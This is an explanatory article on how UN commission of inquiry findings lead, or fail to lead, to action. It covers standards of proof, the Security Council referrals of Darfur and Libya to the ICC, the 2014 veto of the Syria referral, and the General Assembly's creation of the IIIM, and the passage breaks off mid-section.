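# From UN commission findings to binding action: vetoed court referrals and the investigative mechanisms that followed

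## What a commission's finding is and who can act on it

A United Nations commission of inquiry is a temporary body that investigates alleged violations of human rights law and the laws of war, reports publicly, and recommends what governments and courts should do. It cannot arrest a suspect, impose a sanction or order an army to stop. The commission on Syria produced more than thirty reports on war crimes, crimes against humanity and other violations between 2011 and 2025, but in 2014 Russia and China vetoed an attempt by other states to refer the situation to the International Criminal Court (ICC).

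A commission's finding has consequences only if another body decides to act on it, for example by passing a resolution or issuing an arrest warrant. These bodies have different rules about who can block a decision and how much proof it requires, and these rules explain much of what happens to a finding after publication.

### Commissions of inquiry

The UN uses "commission of inquiry" and "fact-finding mission" for the same kind of body. *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions* (2015), a handbook from the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), describes these bodies as temporary and non-judicial. By 2015, OHCHR had supported or sent out close to fifty of them in about two decades.

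Several parts of the UN can create a commission. The Security Council set up inquiries into the former Yugoslavia in 1992 and Darfur in 2004, the General Assembly set up a group of experts on Cambodia in 1997, and the Secretary-General set up a commission on Guinea in 2009. The High Commissioner can also act alone, and did so in 2005 over events in Andijan, Uzbekistan. But in the years before the handbook appeared, most commissions came from the Human Rights Council, whose 47 member states the General Assembly elects. These included the commissions on Libya, Syria and North Korea.

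The body that creates a commission also sets its mandate, which can be narrow or very wide. A 2004 commission on Côte d'Ivoire had to investigate violations connected with a single planned march in Abidjan. The Syria commission's mandate covers every alleged violation of human rights law since March 2011 and includes attribution where possible. Attribution means identifying who carried out an act, which goes further than establishing that it happened.

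Commissioners depend on governments for access. When the Human Rights Council created the North Korea commission, it "urged" the government to allow unrestricted visits but could not compel it to. OHCHR explains that when a government keeps investigators out, they interview witnesses in neighbouring countries and rely more on official statements and public material. The Syria commission started work in September 2011 and first obtained access to the country in December 2024.

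### "Reasonable grounds to believe"

Most commissions ask whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that something happened, or use the similar phrase "reasonable suspicion". Commissions do not establish guilt or use the criminal courts' standard of proof. For the North Korea commission, the test was whether it had reliable information, consistent with other material, from which "a reasonable and ordinarily prudent person would have reason to believe" that the incident or pattern of conduct had occurred. This test does not require a commission to exclude every other explanation.

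A few commissions have instead used the "balance of probabilities", which asks whether something is more likely than not and which lawyers usually rank higher. These labels are imprecise. The handbook lists a 2010 mission on Israel's interception of an aid flotilla under this standard, but the mission's members reported that they "felt sure" of their conclusions, which seems a much higher standard. OHCHR therefore advises each commission to name its standard and explain it in the report.

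The Syrian commission applied its standard to the Houla massacre of May 2012. In June the commissioners could not rule out any of three possible perpetrators, although they thought it unlikely that anti-government fighters were responsible. By August, after more investigation, they had concluded that there was a reasonable basis to believe the killers were aligned with the government, partly because they had found no credible information to support the other possibilities. This reasoning is sensible for investigators working from outside a closed country, but it would be a weak basis for convicting a particular officer.

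Commissions can report early and from a distance because their standard of proof is low, but an accused government can then object that their findings do not prove the crime. Myanmar did so at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), in the case over its army's 2017 offensive against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. According to The Financial Express' *Rohingya survivors expect UN's highest court to find Myanmar committed genocide*, Myanmar's lawyers called the UN mission biased and argued that its conclusions fell short of the standard of proof required for genocide.

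Even with more proof, a commission's recommendations would not be binding. A commission has only the powers that the body creating it can give, and neither the Human Rights Council nor the General Assembly can order a state to prosecute its generals. The Security Council can give orders, but it sends commissions to investigate and advise, and its members have to vote again to act on the advice.

### The UN's political organs

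Article 25 of the United Nations Charter commits every member state to "accept and carry out" the Security Council's decisions. The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII. To use them, it must first determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then require economic sanctions or the breaking of diplomatic relations under Article 41, or turn to armed force under Article 42 if it considers such measures inadequate.

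Under Article 27(3), a substantive resolution needs nine votes from the fifteen members, including the "concurring votes" of the five permanent ones: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In practice, a permanent member's negative vote, known as the veto, defeats a resolution but its abstention does not, as the United Nations' *Voting System* explains, although the wording read literally would require all five to vote in favour. Resolution 2504, on aid deliveries into Syria, passed in January 2020 although four of the five abstained, which according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* had happened only three times before. A draft with eight votes in favour and seven abstentions fails even without a veto. Procedural decisions also need nine votes but cannot be vetoed.

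To keep states from judging their own case, the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on decisions under Chapter VI, which deals with peaceful settlement. It has no such rule for Chapter VII, under which the Security Council imposes sanctions and makes ICC referrals. A permanent member can therefore veto a measure aimed at its own forces or an ally's.

Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly and none has a veto, but the Assembly can only make recommendations. Those on peace and security need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Article 12 also bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute or situation while the Security Council is exercising its functions on that matter, unless the Council asks for them. Article 22 lets the Assembly create the subsidiary bodies it needs, and the Human Rights Council can also create investigative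 bodies without a veto. Both can therefore keep an investigation going when the Security Council is deadlocked, but neither can compel the state under investigation to cooperate.

### Three routes to the International Criminal Court

The ICC tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, a situation can reach its prosecutor in three ways. ("Situation" here means a conflict or a set of events. The charges against particular people come later.)

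A member state can refer the situation. It need not be the victim, and it should supply whatever supporting documents it has.

The prosecutor can also start without a referral, using information from states, UN organs, non-governmental organisations or other reliable sources, so a commission's report can enter the process directly. The prosecutor must then persuade a panel of judges, the Pre-Trial Chamber, that there is a reasonable basis to proceed. If the judges refuse, the prosecutor may apply again with new facts.

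On both of these routes, the Court has jurisdiction only if the crime took place on a member's territory, the suspect is a member's national, or a non-member concerned accepts its jurisdiction. The rules for aggression are narrower. The Court therefore normally cannot act on crimes that a non-member's own forces commit on its own territory.

The remaining route, a Security Council referral under Chapter VII, removes that limit. Syria had not joined the Court in 2014, so the Court's ability to act there largely depended on the Council's vote. Case Matrix Network's *Article 53* explains that after a referral from the Council or a member state, the prosecutor must open an investigation unless there is no reasonable basis for one, and the judges review only a decision not to proceed.

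Article 16 also lets the Council suspend a Court investigation or prosecution for twelve months at a time. Suspension also requires a resolution, so a single veto can block it and allow the investigation or prosecution to continue.

### National courts and the International Court of Justice

The ICC is meant as a backstop to national courts. Article 17 makes a case inadmissible when a state with jurisdiction is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. That state may be far from where the crime took place, because some countries give their courts universal jurisdiction, the power to try certain grave crimes wherever and by whomever they were committed. A prosecutor in such a country doesn't need a UN vote but may struggle to get custody of the suspect.

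Legal disputes between states go to a different court, the ICJ. According to IIMM's *ICJ*, it cannot prosecute individuals, and only states can bring a case. The Court also needs a basis for jurisdiction. The Gambia sued Myanmar under Article IX of the Genocide Convention, which sends disputes about that treaty to the Court. The Gambia won on 19 November 2026, the first time in its eighty years that the Court had found a state to have committed genocide, as AFP reported in *Myanmar guilty of genocide against Rohingya, says top UN court* (2026). ICJ judgments bind the parties, but if the losing state refuses to comply, the winner's recourse under the Charter is to the Security Council, where the veto applies again.

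### How much proof each decision needs

| Decision | Who takes it | Standard of proof | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission finding | Independent experts | Usually reasonable grounds to believe | A public report with recommendations |
| ICC arrest warrant | Pre-trial judges | Reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime | Member states must arrest the suspect |
| Confirmation of ICC charges | Pre-trial judges | Substantial grounds to believe | The case goes to trial |
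| Criminal conviction | Trial court | Beyond reasonable doubt | Punishment |
| ICJ finding of genocide | ICJ judges | Fully conclusive evidence | A judgment binding on the state |

The top two rows both use the words "reasonable grounds to believe". Article 58 of the Rome Statute, reproduced in University of Nottingham's *Rome Statute Art. 58*, requires the judges to issue a warrant if there are such grounds to believe that the person committed a crime within the Court's jurisdiction, and if arrest appears necessary, for example to secure the person's appearance at trial. A commission that meets the same standard still has no power to issue a warrant. Its findings often concern an incident or a pattern of conduct, whereas a warrant requires a named person and a link between that person and the crime.

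Even the ICC's prosecutor cannot issue an arrest warrant. In August 2018 the UN mission on Myanmar called for the investigation and prosecution of the country's military chief, Min Aung Hlaing. In November 2024 the prosecutor applied for a warrant against him, citing "reasonable grounds to believe" that he bore criminal responsibility for deporting and persecuting Rohingya. The mission had worded its standard the same way six years earlier. JURIST's *ICC prosecutor seeks arrest warrant for Myanmar military chief over Rohingya crimes* noted that the decision then lay with the judges.

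The standard of proof rises from there. To have charges confirmed, the prosecutor must support each one with enough evidence to establish "substantial grounds to believe" that the person committed the crime (Article 61, Public.Law's *Rome Statute*). A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The legal scholars Aksenova and Bergsmo add that criminal trials require some verification of the evidence. They note that the international tribunals for Rwanda, Lebanon, Cambodia and the former Yugoslavia all grew out of earlier fact-finding missions but then gathered and processed their own evidence.

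In genocide cases, the ICJ is about as strict as a criminal court. The state that sues carries the burden of proof, and Just Security explains that it can lose even if the other side produces no evidence. It must also prove an intent to destroy a group, in whole or in part, as such. The judges can infer this intent from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference would be reasonable. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026), written six months before the judgment, argued that these tests were designed to make genocide findings "institutionally rare"; the court has made one in eighty years.

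A commission's report can still carry weight under such a standard. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice spent 24 paragraphs on fact-finding by third parties. *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), by the international lawyer Marko Milanovic in EJIL: Talk!, reports that the judges saw the UN mission's lower standard as a reason for some caution, but found its methods rigorous and on the whole thought it more credible than similar sources in earlier cases. Myanmar's lawyers were right that the mission had worked to a lower standard, but its reports still had value as evidence.

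### The choices open to someone with a finding

A government that wants to act on a commission's findings can first ask the Security Council to refer the situation to the ICC. If a veto blocks the referral, the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council can create an investigative mechanism, a standing body that collects evidence for courts but does not prosecute. The General Assembly created one for Syria in 2016, and the Human Rights Council created one for Myanmar in 2018. The mechanism's staff can use the evidence to build case files that link named suspects to specific crimes, and prosecutors can bring those files to national courts or the ICC. A state can also sue the responsible state at the ICJ if a treaty gives the Court jurisdiction.

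Some treaties have their own organs that can act on a finding. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, can decide under its rules how to respond to a finding about chemical weapons. States can also agree on the consequence of a finding before anyone makes it. Under a procedure called snapback, earlier sanctions return automatically unless the Security Council adopts a resolution to keep them lifted, and a permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto that resolution.

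## Asking the Security Council to refer a case to the International Criminal Court

The Security Council has referred two situations to the ICC: the Darfur region of western Sudan in 2005 and Libya in 2011. Russia and China vetoed a third referral, of Syria, in 2014. UN investigators also recommended referrals for North Korea and Myanmar, but no state has put a draft resolution on either to a vote.

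A referral usually begins with a recommendation from a commission or a senior UN official. A Council member then drafts a resolution and negotiates it with the other members, especially the permanent ones. Most of the negotiation is about whose nationals the Court may not prosecute, who pays for the investigation and which states have to cooperate. If the resolution passes, the Court still depends on governments to arrest the people it charges.

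### Darfur: the commission and its sealed list

War broke out in Darfur in 2003 between rebel groups and the Sudanese government, which used both its army and militias known as the Janjaweed. In September 2004 the Security Council asked Secretary-General Kofi Annan to set up a commission to investigate violations by all sides, determine whether genocide had occurred, and identify the perpetrators. Annan appointed five people, led by the Italian judge Antonio Cassese, and gave them three months. Unlike the later commission on Syria, the commission got into the country quickly and spent about three weeks there over two visits.

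The UN's *Report of the International Commission of Inquiry on Darfur to the Secretary-General* (2005) concluded that government forces and the Janjaweed had killed, tortured and raped civilians and destroyed villages across Darfur. These attacks were widespread and systematic, and so might amount to crimes against humanity. The conflict had displaced 1.65 million people within Darfur and driven more than 200,000 into Chad. The commission also found credible evidence that rebels had murdered civilians and pillaged.

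The commissioners found that the central government had not pursued a genocidal policy. The people who planned the attacks seemed to want to drive villagers from their homes as a way of fighting the rebels, rather than to destroy a group. Individual officials might still have acted with genocidal intent, but the commissioners left that for a court to decide.

The commission identified 51 suspects: ten senior officials of the central government, 17 local officials, 14 members of the Janjaweed, seven rebels and three officers of a foreign army who had joined the fighting in a personal capacity. It named someone only if reliable material, consistent with other verified circumstances, tended to show that the person "may reasonably be suspected" of involvement in a crime. The commissioners said that identifying suspects was not a judgement of guilt.

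The commission kept the suspects' names secret. Publishing them would have been unfair to people who had had no chance to defend themselves. The commission also had no power to prosecute and had not taken signed witness statements. Suspects might also have worked out which witnesses had spoken to the investigators and harassed or killed them. The commission therefore gave Annan the names in a sealed file, for the ICC's prosecutor to use as he saw fit, and gave a second file with its evidence to the High Commissioner for Human Rights.

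The commission "strongly" recommended an immediate referral to the ICC because it considered Sudan's courts both unable and unwilling to deal with the crimes. Annan supported the Court, but according to UN News' *UN commission finds Sudanese Government responsible for crimes in Darfur*, he said the decision belonged to the Security Council.

### Resolution 1593 and the price of an American abstention

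The United States was the main obstacle to a referral. It had reached a graver conclusion than the commission, declaring in September 2004 that genocide had occurred in Darfur, but it opposed the ICC, mainly because the Court claimed jurisdiction over nationals of states that had never joined it. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Report Says Darfur Violence Is Not Genocide* reported that the US had proposed a separate tribunal in Tanzania. Nigeria, on behalf of the African Union, proposed an African panel for criminal justice and reconciliation.

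The Council argued for two months before adopting resolution 1593, submitted by the United Kingdom, late on 31 March 2005. Eleven members voted in favour, none voted against and four abstained. According to a UN press release (2005), the referral covered events in Darfur from 1 July 2002.

The US abstained instead of vetoing the resolution, and obtained several concessions in return. The resolution gave states outside the Court, other than Sudan, exclusive jurisdiction over their own personnel for acts connected with operations in Sudan that the Council or the African Union had authorised, so an American soldier on such a mission could be tried only in American courts. The UN would pay none of the costs, which fell to the Court's members and voluntary donors. The Council also took note of agreements in which other countries had promised not to surrender Americans to the Court, and the US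 had signed 99 of these by then.

The record of the UN Security Council's *5158th meeting* (2005) shows that the four abstaining states saw the referral differently. Brazil supported the referral and was willing to accept a limited immunity, but thought the final text interfered too much with an independent court. Algeria complained that the Council had barely looked at the African Union's proposal. China wanted Sudanese courts to try the suspects and said a referral without Sudan's consent could damage peace talks. It also objected in principle to the Court exercising jurisdiction over a non-member against its will. The concessions allowed the US to abstain, but its ambassador repeated its objections to the Court.

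Several states that voted in favour also disliked the concessions. The Philippine ambassador said that the exemption was killing the Court's credibility, "softly, perhaps, but killing it nevertheless". Sudan's representative used the exemption to attack the whole decision. He pointed out that Sudan had not joined the Court either, yet the exemption protected only other non-members. He called the Court "simply a stick used for weak States". The argument was self-serving, since his government was under investigation, but the exemption did treat Sudan differently from other non-members.

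### Warrants without arrests

The ICC has no police force. Resolution 1593 required Sudan and the other parties to the conflict to cooperate with the Court, but only urged other states to do so. The Rome Statute requires the Court's members to carry out its warrants, but non-members other than Sudan had no such duty.

The Court's judges issued an arrest warrant for Omar al-Bashir, Sudan's president, in 2009 and a second in 2010 that added genocide to the charges. Sudan refused to surrender him. He travelled abroad, including to Chad and Nigeria, which were members of the Court but let him return home. In December 2014 the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, told the Security Council that she was suspending active investigations in Darfur because the Council had done so little to secure arrests.

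Sudan's army overthrew al-Bashir in April 2019 and the authorities detained him but did not send him to The Hague. In December 2025 Radio Dabanga's *ICC sentences Sudan Janjaweed leader Ali Kushayb to 20 years* still listed him as wanted, along with a former defence minister and a former interior minister.

The only person the Court has convicted in the Darfur situation is Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a Janjaweed leader known as Ali Kushayb. He surrendered in the Central African Republic in June 2020, thirteen years after judges issued a warrant for him. On 6 October 2025 a trial chamber convicted him on 27 counts of war crimes and crimes against humanity committed in West Darfur in 2003 and 2004. This was the Court's first conviction in any situation the Security Council had referred, and it came more than twenty years after the referral.

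The judges sentenced him to 20 years in prison on 9 December 2025 and deducted the time he had spent in detention (ICC, *Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman (‘Ali Kushayb’) Sentenced*, 2025). His lawyers had given notice of an appeal against the conviction on 6 November. The Appeals Chamber was dealing with that appeal in January 2026 (ICC, 2026). In September, the judges heard requests for reparations for his victims (Radio Dabanga, *ICC hears calls for reparations for Ali Kushayb victims in Darfur*, 2026).

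Another Darfur case, over an attack on peacekeepers almost twenty years earlier, collapsed in the same year. Prosecutors had charged Abdallah Banda, a rebel commander, but he remained a fugitive. In July 2026 the judges ended the proceedings and withdrew the warrant after the prosecution decided not to go on. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reported that the judges deplored the prosecution's position and left open the possibility of a new case. By then Banda was a general in the Sudanese armed forces, as Anderson (2026) noted in *Banda*, even though Sudan was the state with the clearest duty to arrest him.

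### Libya: a referral before any report

Unlike the Darfur referral, which followed a commission's report, the Security Council's referral of Libya came before a commission had investigated anything. Protests began in Benghazi on 15 February 2011, and the forces of Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, fired on demonstrators. The Human Rights Council created a commission of inquiry on 25 February. The next day, the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1970, which referred events since 15 February to the ICC. The commission published its first report that June.

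The Council relied instead on news of the killings, statements by regional organisations and a warning from the High Commissioner for Human Rights that crimes against humanity might be taking place. Libya's own diplomats, who had turned against Gaddafi, also pleaded with the Council on 25 February for a "swift, decisive and courageous resolution". On the day of the vote, Libya's ambassador supported the proposed measures in a letter, which India understood as a call for the referral.

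The record of the UN Security Council's *6491st meeting* (2011) suggests that these appeals mattered more to the doubtful states than any legal assessment of the evidence. India, which had not joined the Court, would have preferred a more gradual approach. It agreed to the referral because of the ambassador's letter and because African and Middle Eastern members thought it could stop the violence. China cited the "special situation" in Libya and the views of Arab and African countries. The African Union and the League of Arab States had condemned the violence.

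Russia also voted for the referral. Its ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, stressed that the resolution did not authorise military intervention. In 2014, he expressed a very different view of the referral.

The resolution again exempted the personnel of non-member states and left the costs to the Court. It also imposed an arms embargo, travel bans and asset freezes. The following month the Council adopted a separate resolution authorising force to protect civilians, and a NATO bombing campaign helped the rebels overthrow Gaddafi.

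The referral was quick, but arrests were as difficult as in Darfur. The Court issued warrants for Gaddafi, his son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief in June 2011. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October, and the Libyans who captured his son did not hand him over to the Court. In June 2012 Libyans detained four members of the Court's staff for almost four weeks. When judges convicted Kushayb in 2025, no Libyan case had led to a conviction.

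### How France negotiated the Syria draft

Evidence of crimes in Syria accumulated for years before anyone tabled a referral. Navi Pillay, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, first called for one in August 2011. In January 2013 Switzerland sent the Council a letter from 58 states making the same request. The following month the commission of inquiry concluded that the ICC was the appropriate place to pursue the crimes, according to UN News' *Russia, China block Security Council referral of Syria to International Criminal Court*.

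France waited until peace talks in Geneva had failed in February 2014, then arranged two briefings for Council members. On 8 April Pillay told them that the commission had produced massive evidence of war crimes and crimes against humanity, and that responsibility reached President Bashar al-Assad. A week later the members saw photographs of starved and tortured bodies from Syrian government prisons. A man using the name Caesar, who had worked for the military police, had reportedly supplied about 55,000 such images.

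*Syria* (2014), by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. France and the US negotiated for about four weeks. The five permanent members received a text on 7 May and the whole Council on 12 May, which left time for one round of negotiations with all fifteen members before France moved to a vote.

To make the draft easier for Russia to accept, France did not assign blame. The Court would investigate the Syrian authorities, pro-government militias and armed opposition groups alike. Russia did not change its position, but the draft's wording made it harder to call the text one-sided.

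The United States would support the draft only with more specific wording. Israel had captured the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967 and still occupied them. Because the Court's jurisdiction can depend on where a crime takes place, a referral of all crimes on Syrian territory could have covered Israeli conduct in the Golan. The draft therefore limited the referral to the fighting from March 2011 onwards among Syria's government, pro-government militias and the armed opposition. UN diplomats quoted by The Moscow Times (2014) said the US agreed to support the text after ensuring that Israel would be safe from prosecution over the Golan.

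This wording might not have bound the Court. Lawfare wrote that it would "purportedly" limit the referral. Argentina, which sat on the Council in 2014, argued that the Council could not amend the Rome Statute and that the Court would decide the extent of its own jurisdiction.

The US also wanted a wider exemption for personnel from non-member states. The Darfur and Libya resolutions had exempted them only in operations that the Council or, in Darfur, the African Union had authorised. An attempt to drop this condition during the talks with France and the United Kingdom would have protected soldiers on missions that governments launched on their own. It failed, and France's ambassador, Gérard Araud, assured Just Security that the exemption resembled the earlier ones. The condition could soon have become important, because the US began bombing targets in Syria that September and Russia did so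 a year later, neither with express authorisation from the Council.

As before, a clause ruled out UN funding for the referral. Argentina and Chile objected that the Rome Statute leaves the funding of such referrals to the General Assembly. Other members agreed but accepted the clause because congressional restrictions would otherwise have prevented the US from voting in favour.

France also tried to avoid repeating the problems of the Darfur referral. An early version of its draft resolution committed the Council to follow up on cooperation, arrests and the transfer of suspects. According to Security Council Report, this may have been uncomfortable for Chad and Nigeria, which had both received al-Bashir. A late amendment replaced the detailed paragraph with a general promise of "effective follow-up".

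### The vote of 22 May 2014

By the day of the vote, 65 states had sponsored the draft, including Libya, which the Council had referred to the ICC three years earlier. Thirteen Council members voted for the draft, and the other two, Russia and China, vetoed it. It was the first veto of an ICC referral and the fourth veto on Syria in three years.

Rwanda voted for the draft although it had not joined the Court and often criticised it. Argentina also voted for the draft but refused to sponsor it because of the exemption and the funding clause. Chad supported the draft too but regretted the exemption.

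The record of the UN Security Council's *7180th meeting* (2014) contains both vetoing states' explanations. Russia's representative, Vitaly Churkin, said he understood the feelings of the states that supported the draft, but not why France had forced a vote when it knew what the result would be. He said the permanent members had achieved results in Syria when they were united, such as the agreement to destroy its chemical weapons. He argued that peace had to come before justice, and that under the 2012 Geneva communiqué, accountability and reconciliation belonged together and Syrians would take the lead.

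He also suspected an attempt to "create a pretext for armed intervention in the Syrian conflict". His main example was Libya, where he said the 2011 referral had "added fuel to the flames of conflict" and the Court had then ignored civilian deaths from NATO bombing. He dismissed the Caesar photographs as unconfirmed information from unverifiable sources. He accused the US of recommending the Court to others while staying outside it and demanding an exemption for its own citizens.

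China's deputy ambassador, Wang Min, gave three reasons. First, he said that any use of the ICC should respect "State judicial sovereignty" and the principle that national courts come first, and that China had general reservations about Council referrals. Second, a forced referral would undermine trust between the Syrian parties when they urgently needed a ceasefire and a third round of talks. Third, members still disagreed seriously about the draft, and a vote would damage the Council's unity. China denied that it was shielding anyone in Syria.

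France had answered the argument about peace before the vote, when Araud said that a referral could not undermine a peace process because "there is no peace process". Lakhdar Brahimi, the UN envoy, had resigned nine days earlier. In a second speech, Araud added that, by Brahimi's account, the government had blocked the talks by refusing to discuss a political transition and terrorism at the same time. Lithuania and Luxembourg also rejected the idea that the Council had to choose between prosecution and a settlement.

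Later events give little support to the Russian and Chinese argument about a settlement. The war continued for another ten years, and armed groups overthrew Assad in December 2024 without a negotiated transition. But this does not prove that a referral would have shortened the war. Al-Bashir stayed in power for ten years after his first warrant, and Assad might have done the same.

Araud called the claim about military intervention absurd and declined to argue about it. A better answer would have been that a referral does not authorise force, as Churkin himself had pointed out in 2011. The bombing of Libya had required a separate resolution, and Russia could have vetoed one on Syria. Russia still had some reason for its fear, because the US had come close to attacking Syria without the Council's approval in 2013. An indictment of Assad could have made a similar attack easier to defend politically,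 even if it made no legal difference.

Araud said that experts from several countries had examined the photographs and found that nobody could have altered them. This was a good reply to any suggestion of forgery, but it did not fully establish who the victims were or who had killed them. A referral does not need that much proof, because it lets a prosecutor investigate, and judges would have tested the photographs before relying on them.

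Syria's ambassador, Bashar Ja'afari, supported the argument about sovereignty by saying that Syrian courts had investigated 30,000 cases since the crisis began. Australia had argued earlier in the meeting that the Syrian authorities were among the perpetrators. The Rome Statute's protection for genuine national prosecutions would also have still applied after a referral.

The sponsors had no good reply to the charge of double standards. Araud said only that crimes in Tripoli or Baghdad did not excuse crimes in Damascus, which was true but did not explain why some foreign soldiers should be exempt from the Court's jurisdiction. Samantha Power, the US ambassador, did not address the exemption. She argued that the vetoes protected extremist groups as well as Assad, since the Court would have investigated both.

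Power also said that governments had not tabled a referral earlier because they feared a veto. They went ahead in 2014, she said, because the victims deserved to have every Council member counted. The vote recorded all fifteen members' positions but did not give the Court jurisdiction. More than two years later, the General Assembly created an investigative mechanism for Syria without needing the Council's consent.

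### North Korea and Myanmar: referrals that never reached a vote

The North Korea commission published its report in February 2014, three months before the Syria vote. It found that the state had committed crimes against humanity, including in its political prison camps, and recommended a referral. That December the General Assembly voted 116 to 20, with 53 abstentions, to encourage the Security Council to consider one.

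The Council discussed the human rights situation in North Korea after voting on 22 December 2014 to put it on its agenda. The vote was eleven to two, with two abstentions. China and Russia voted against, but they could not veto the decision because it was procedural. China argued that the Council was the wrong place to deal with human rights. No member then put a referral to a vote.

In 2018 the UN mission on Myanmar called for the country's top generals to be prosecuted for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. It recommended that the Council refer the situation to the ICC or create a special tribunal. In October nine members, the minimum required, voted to hear the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman. China, Russia and Bolivia voted against, and three members abstained. Darusman repeated the recommendation in person, but again no draft referral came to a vote.

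In December 2022, almost two years after the military coup in Myanmar, the Council adopted a resolution on the country. It demanded an end to violence and the release of political prisoners but contained no referral. China and Russia abstained. By then the ICC had established narrower jurisdiction, because hundreds of thousands of Rohingya had fled to neighbouring Bangladesh, which is a member of the Court.

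Nobody forced a vote on referring either country, so there is no formal proof that a veto would have followed. But China and Russia had opposed even a discussion, so a sponsor could expect to lose. Sponsoring a referral might also have jeopardised Chinese cooperation on other matters, such as sanctions against North Korea's nuclear programme.

### What decides whether a referral passes

| Situation | What a commission had found | Position of the permanent members | Result |
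|---|---|---|---|
| Darfur, 2005 | Probable war crimes and crimes against humanity; no government policy of genocide | US and China objected but abstained; the others voted in favour | Referral, 11–0 with 4 abstentions |
| Libya, 2011 | Nothing yet | All five voted in favour | Referral, 15–0 |
| Syria, 2014 | War crimes and crimes against humanity, in a series of reports | Russia and China opposed; the others voted in favour | Vetoed, 13–2 |
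| North Korea, from 2014 | Crimes against humanity by the state | China and Russia opposed even a discussion | No vote on a referral |
| Myanmar, from 2018 | War crimes, crimes against humanity and grounds to prosecute generals for genocide | China and Russia opposed even a briefing | No vote on a referral |

The strength of the findings does not explain these results. The Council unanimously referred Libya within two weeks of the first protests, without a commission report. A referral of Syria was vetoed after almost three years of investigation. The Council did not vote on referring Myanmar, although the Myanmar mission had called for generals to face genocide charges. It did refer Darfur, where the commission had found no genocidal policy.

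Protection by a permanent member fits the pattern much better, but this explanation would be circular if the veto were the only evidence of protection. In Syria's case there was earlier evidence, because Russia and China had already vetoed three draft resolutions on the conflict and Russia was selling weapons to the government. For North Korea and Myanmar, the procedural votes show China's and Russia's positions before any referral was proposed.

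Darfur is the difficult case because China objected to the referral in 2005 but abstained. China bought much of Sudan's oil and told the Council that it did not want a referral without Sudan's consent. Its reasons were nearly the same as those it gave for its veto in 2014: sovereignty, the risk to peace talks and its reservations about the Court. One difference is that Russia voted for the Darfur referral, so China would have had to block it alone. The African members were also divided, with Benin and Tanzania in favour and Algeria abstaining. A permanent member's objections are therefore a poor guide to whether it will block a referral unless it is also willing to accept the political consequences of a veto.

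Sponsors can also sometimes avoid a veto by meeting a permanent member's conditions. In 2005 the US objected to the Court as strongly as China did, but its main concern was its own personnel, whom an exemption could protect. In 2014 it also wanted protection for Israel, and France found wording the US could accept. The sponsors could not accommodate Russia on Syria in the same way, because Russia objected to investigating Assad's government, which was the whole purpose of the draft.

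Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and findings had some influence. Romania's ambassador said in 2005 that the Council owed its decision on Darfur to Cassese's commission. In 2014 the presentation of the Caesar photographs seems to have strengthened support for the Syria draft among Chad, Nigeria and Rwanda, according to Security Council Report. All three were elected members with reservations about the Court, and their votes helped bring the total to thirteen. Good evidence can help a sponsor find the nine votes it needs, but it did not persuade either of the states that intended to veto the Syria draft.

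## Creating an investigative mechanism without the Security Council

After Russia and China vetoed the referral of Syria in 2014, investigators kept collecting evidence of crimes that no international court could try. In December 2016 the General Assembly created the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM) to prepare that evidence for prosecutors, before anyone knew which courts would use it. The IIIM was the first body of its kind, and other UN organs soon copied it. The Security Council set up an investigative team for Iraq in 2017. The Human Rights Council created the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) in 2018 and agreed on a mechanism for Afghanistan in 2025.

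The staff of an investigative mechanism collect evidence that a criminal court could accept, but they cannot charge or arrest anyone or force a witness to talk. Supporters argue that a body without these powers does not need the Security Council's authority.

### Where to propose one

States that expect a veto can propose a mechanism in the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council. In both, a simple majority of the votes cast is usually enough, and abstentions do not count as votes. The Assembly requires a two-thirds majority only if the proposal amounts to a recommendation on peace and security.

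A vote in the General Assembly carries more political weight than one in the Human Rights Council, but the sponsors have to win over many more governments. The Human Rights Council often votes with a commission's new report in front of it. It still depends on the Assembly for money, because the Assembly approves the UN budget.

The sponsors' draft resolution sets the mandate, specifying which country and crimes the new body will cover, from what date and for which courts. UN officials tell the members what the proposal would cost. After the vote, the Secretary-General or the High Commissioner for Human Rights writes terms of reference, which set out how the body will work, and the Secretary-General recruits its staff.

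### Liechtenstein, Qatar and resolution 71/248

The proposal for a Syrian mechanism came while the Syrian army was retaking eastern Aleppo from rebels. On 9 December 2016, the General Assembly adopted a Canadian resolution on the fighting. According to Arab Center Washington DC's *Confronting War Crimes in Syria*, the ambassadors of Liechtenstein and Qatar then decided the moment was right to propose a mechanism.

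Egypt's representative complained that most members first saw the draft on Friday 16 December, five days before the vote, and that a small group had handled it like a military secret. Liechtenstein's ambassador, Christian Wenaweser, admitted that he would have liked to talk with many delegations more. But he said the Assembly had missed the best moment to act, and that "the second-best time to do so is today".

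Wenaweser introduced the draft on 21 December on behalf of 59 sponsors. According to the verbatim record of the UN General Assembly (2016), he argued that the Syria commission had repeatedly documented war crimes and crimes against humanity, and that a separate inquiry had confirmed the use of chemical weapons. Disagreement in the Security Council had ruled out a referral, but the Assembly could still have the evidence organised for future trials, even though nobody yet knew where or when they would be held.

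Several features of the draft made it easier to support. The mechanism would cover crimes by every party to the conflict. Syria's own courts would keep primary responsibility for prosecution, and other courts would step in only where Syria's did not offer fair proceedings. Voluntary contributions would fund the mechanism at first, so UN officials could tell members that the resolution would not add to the 2016–2017 budget.

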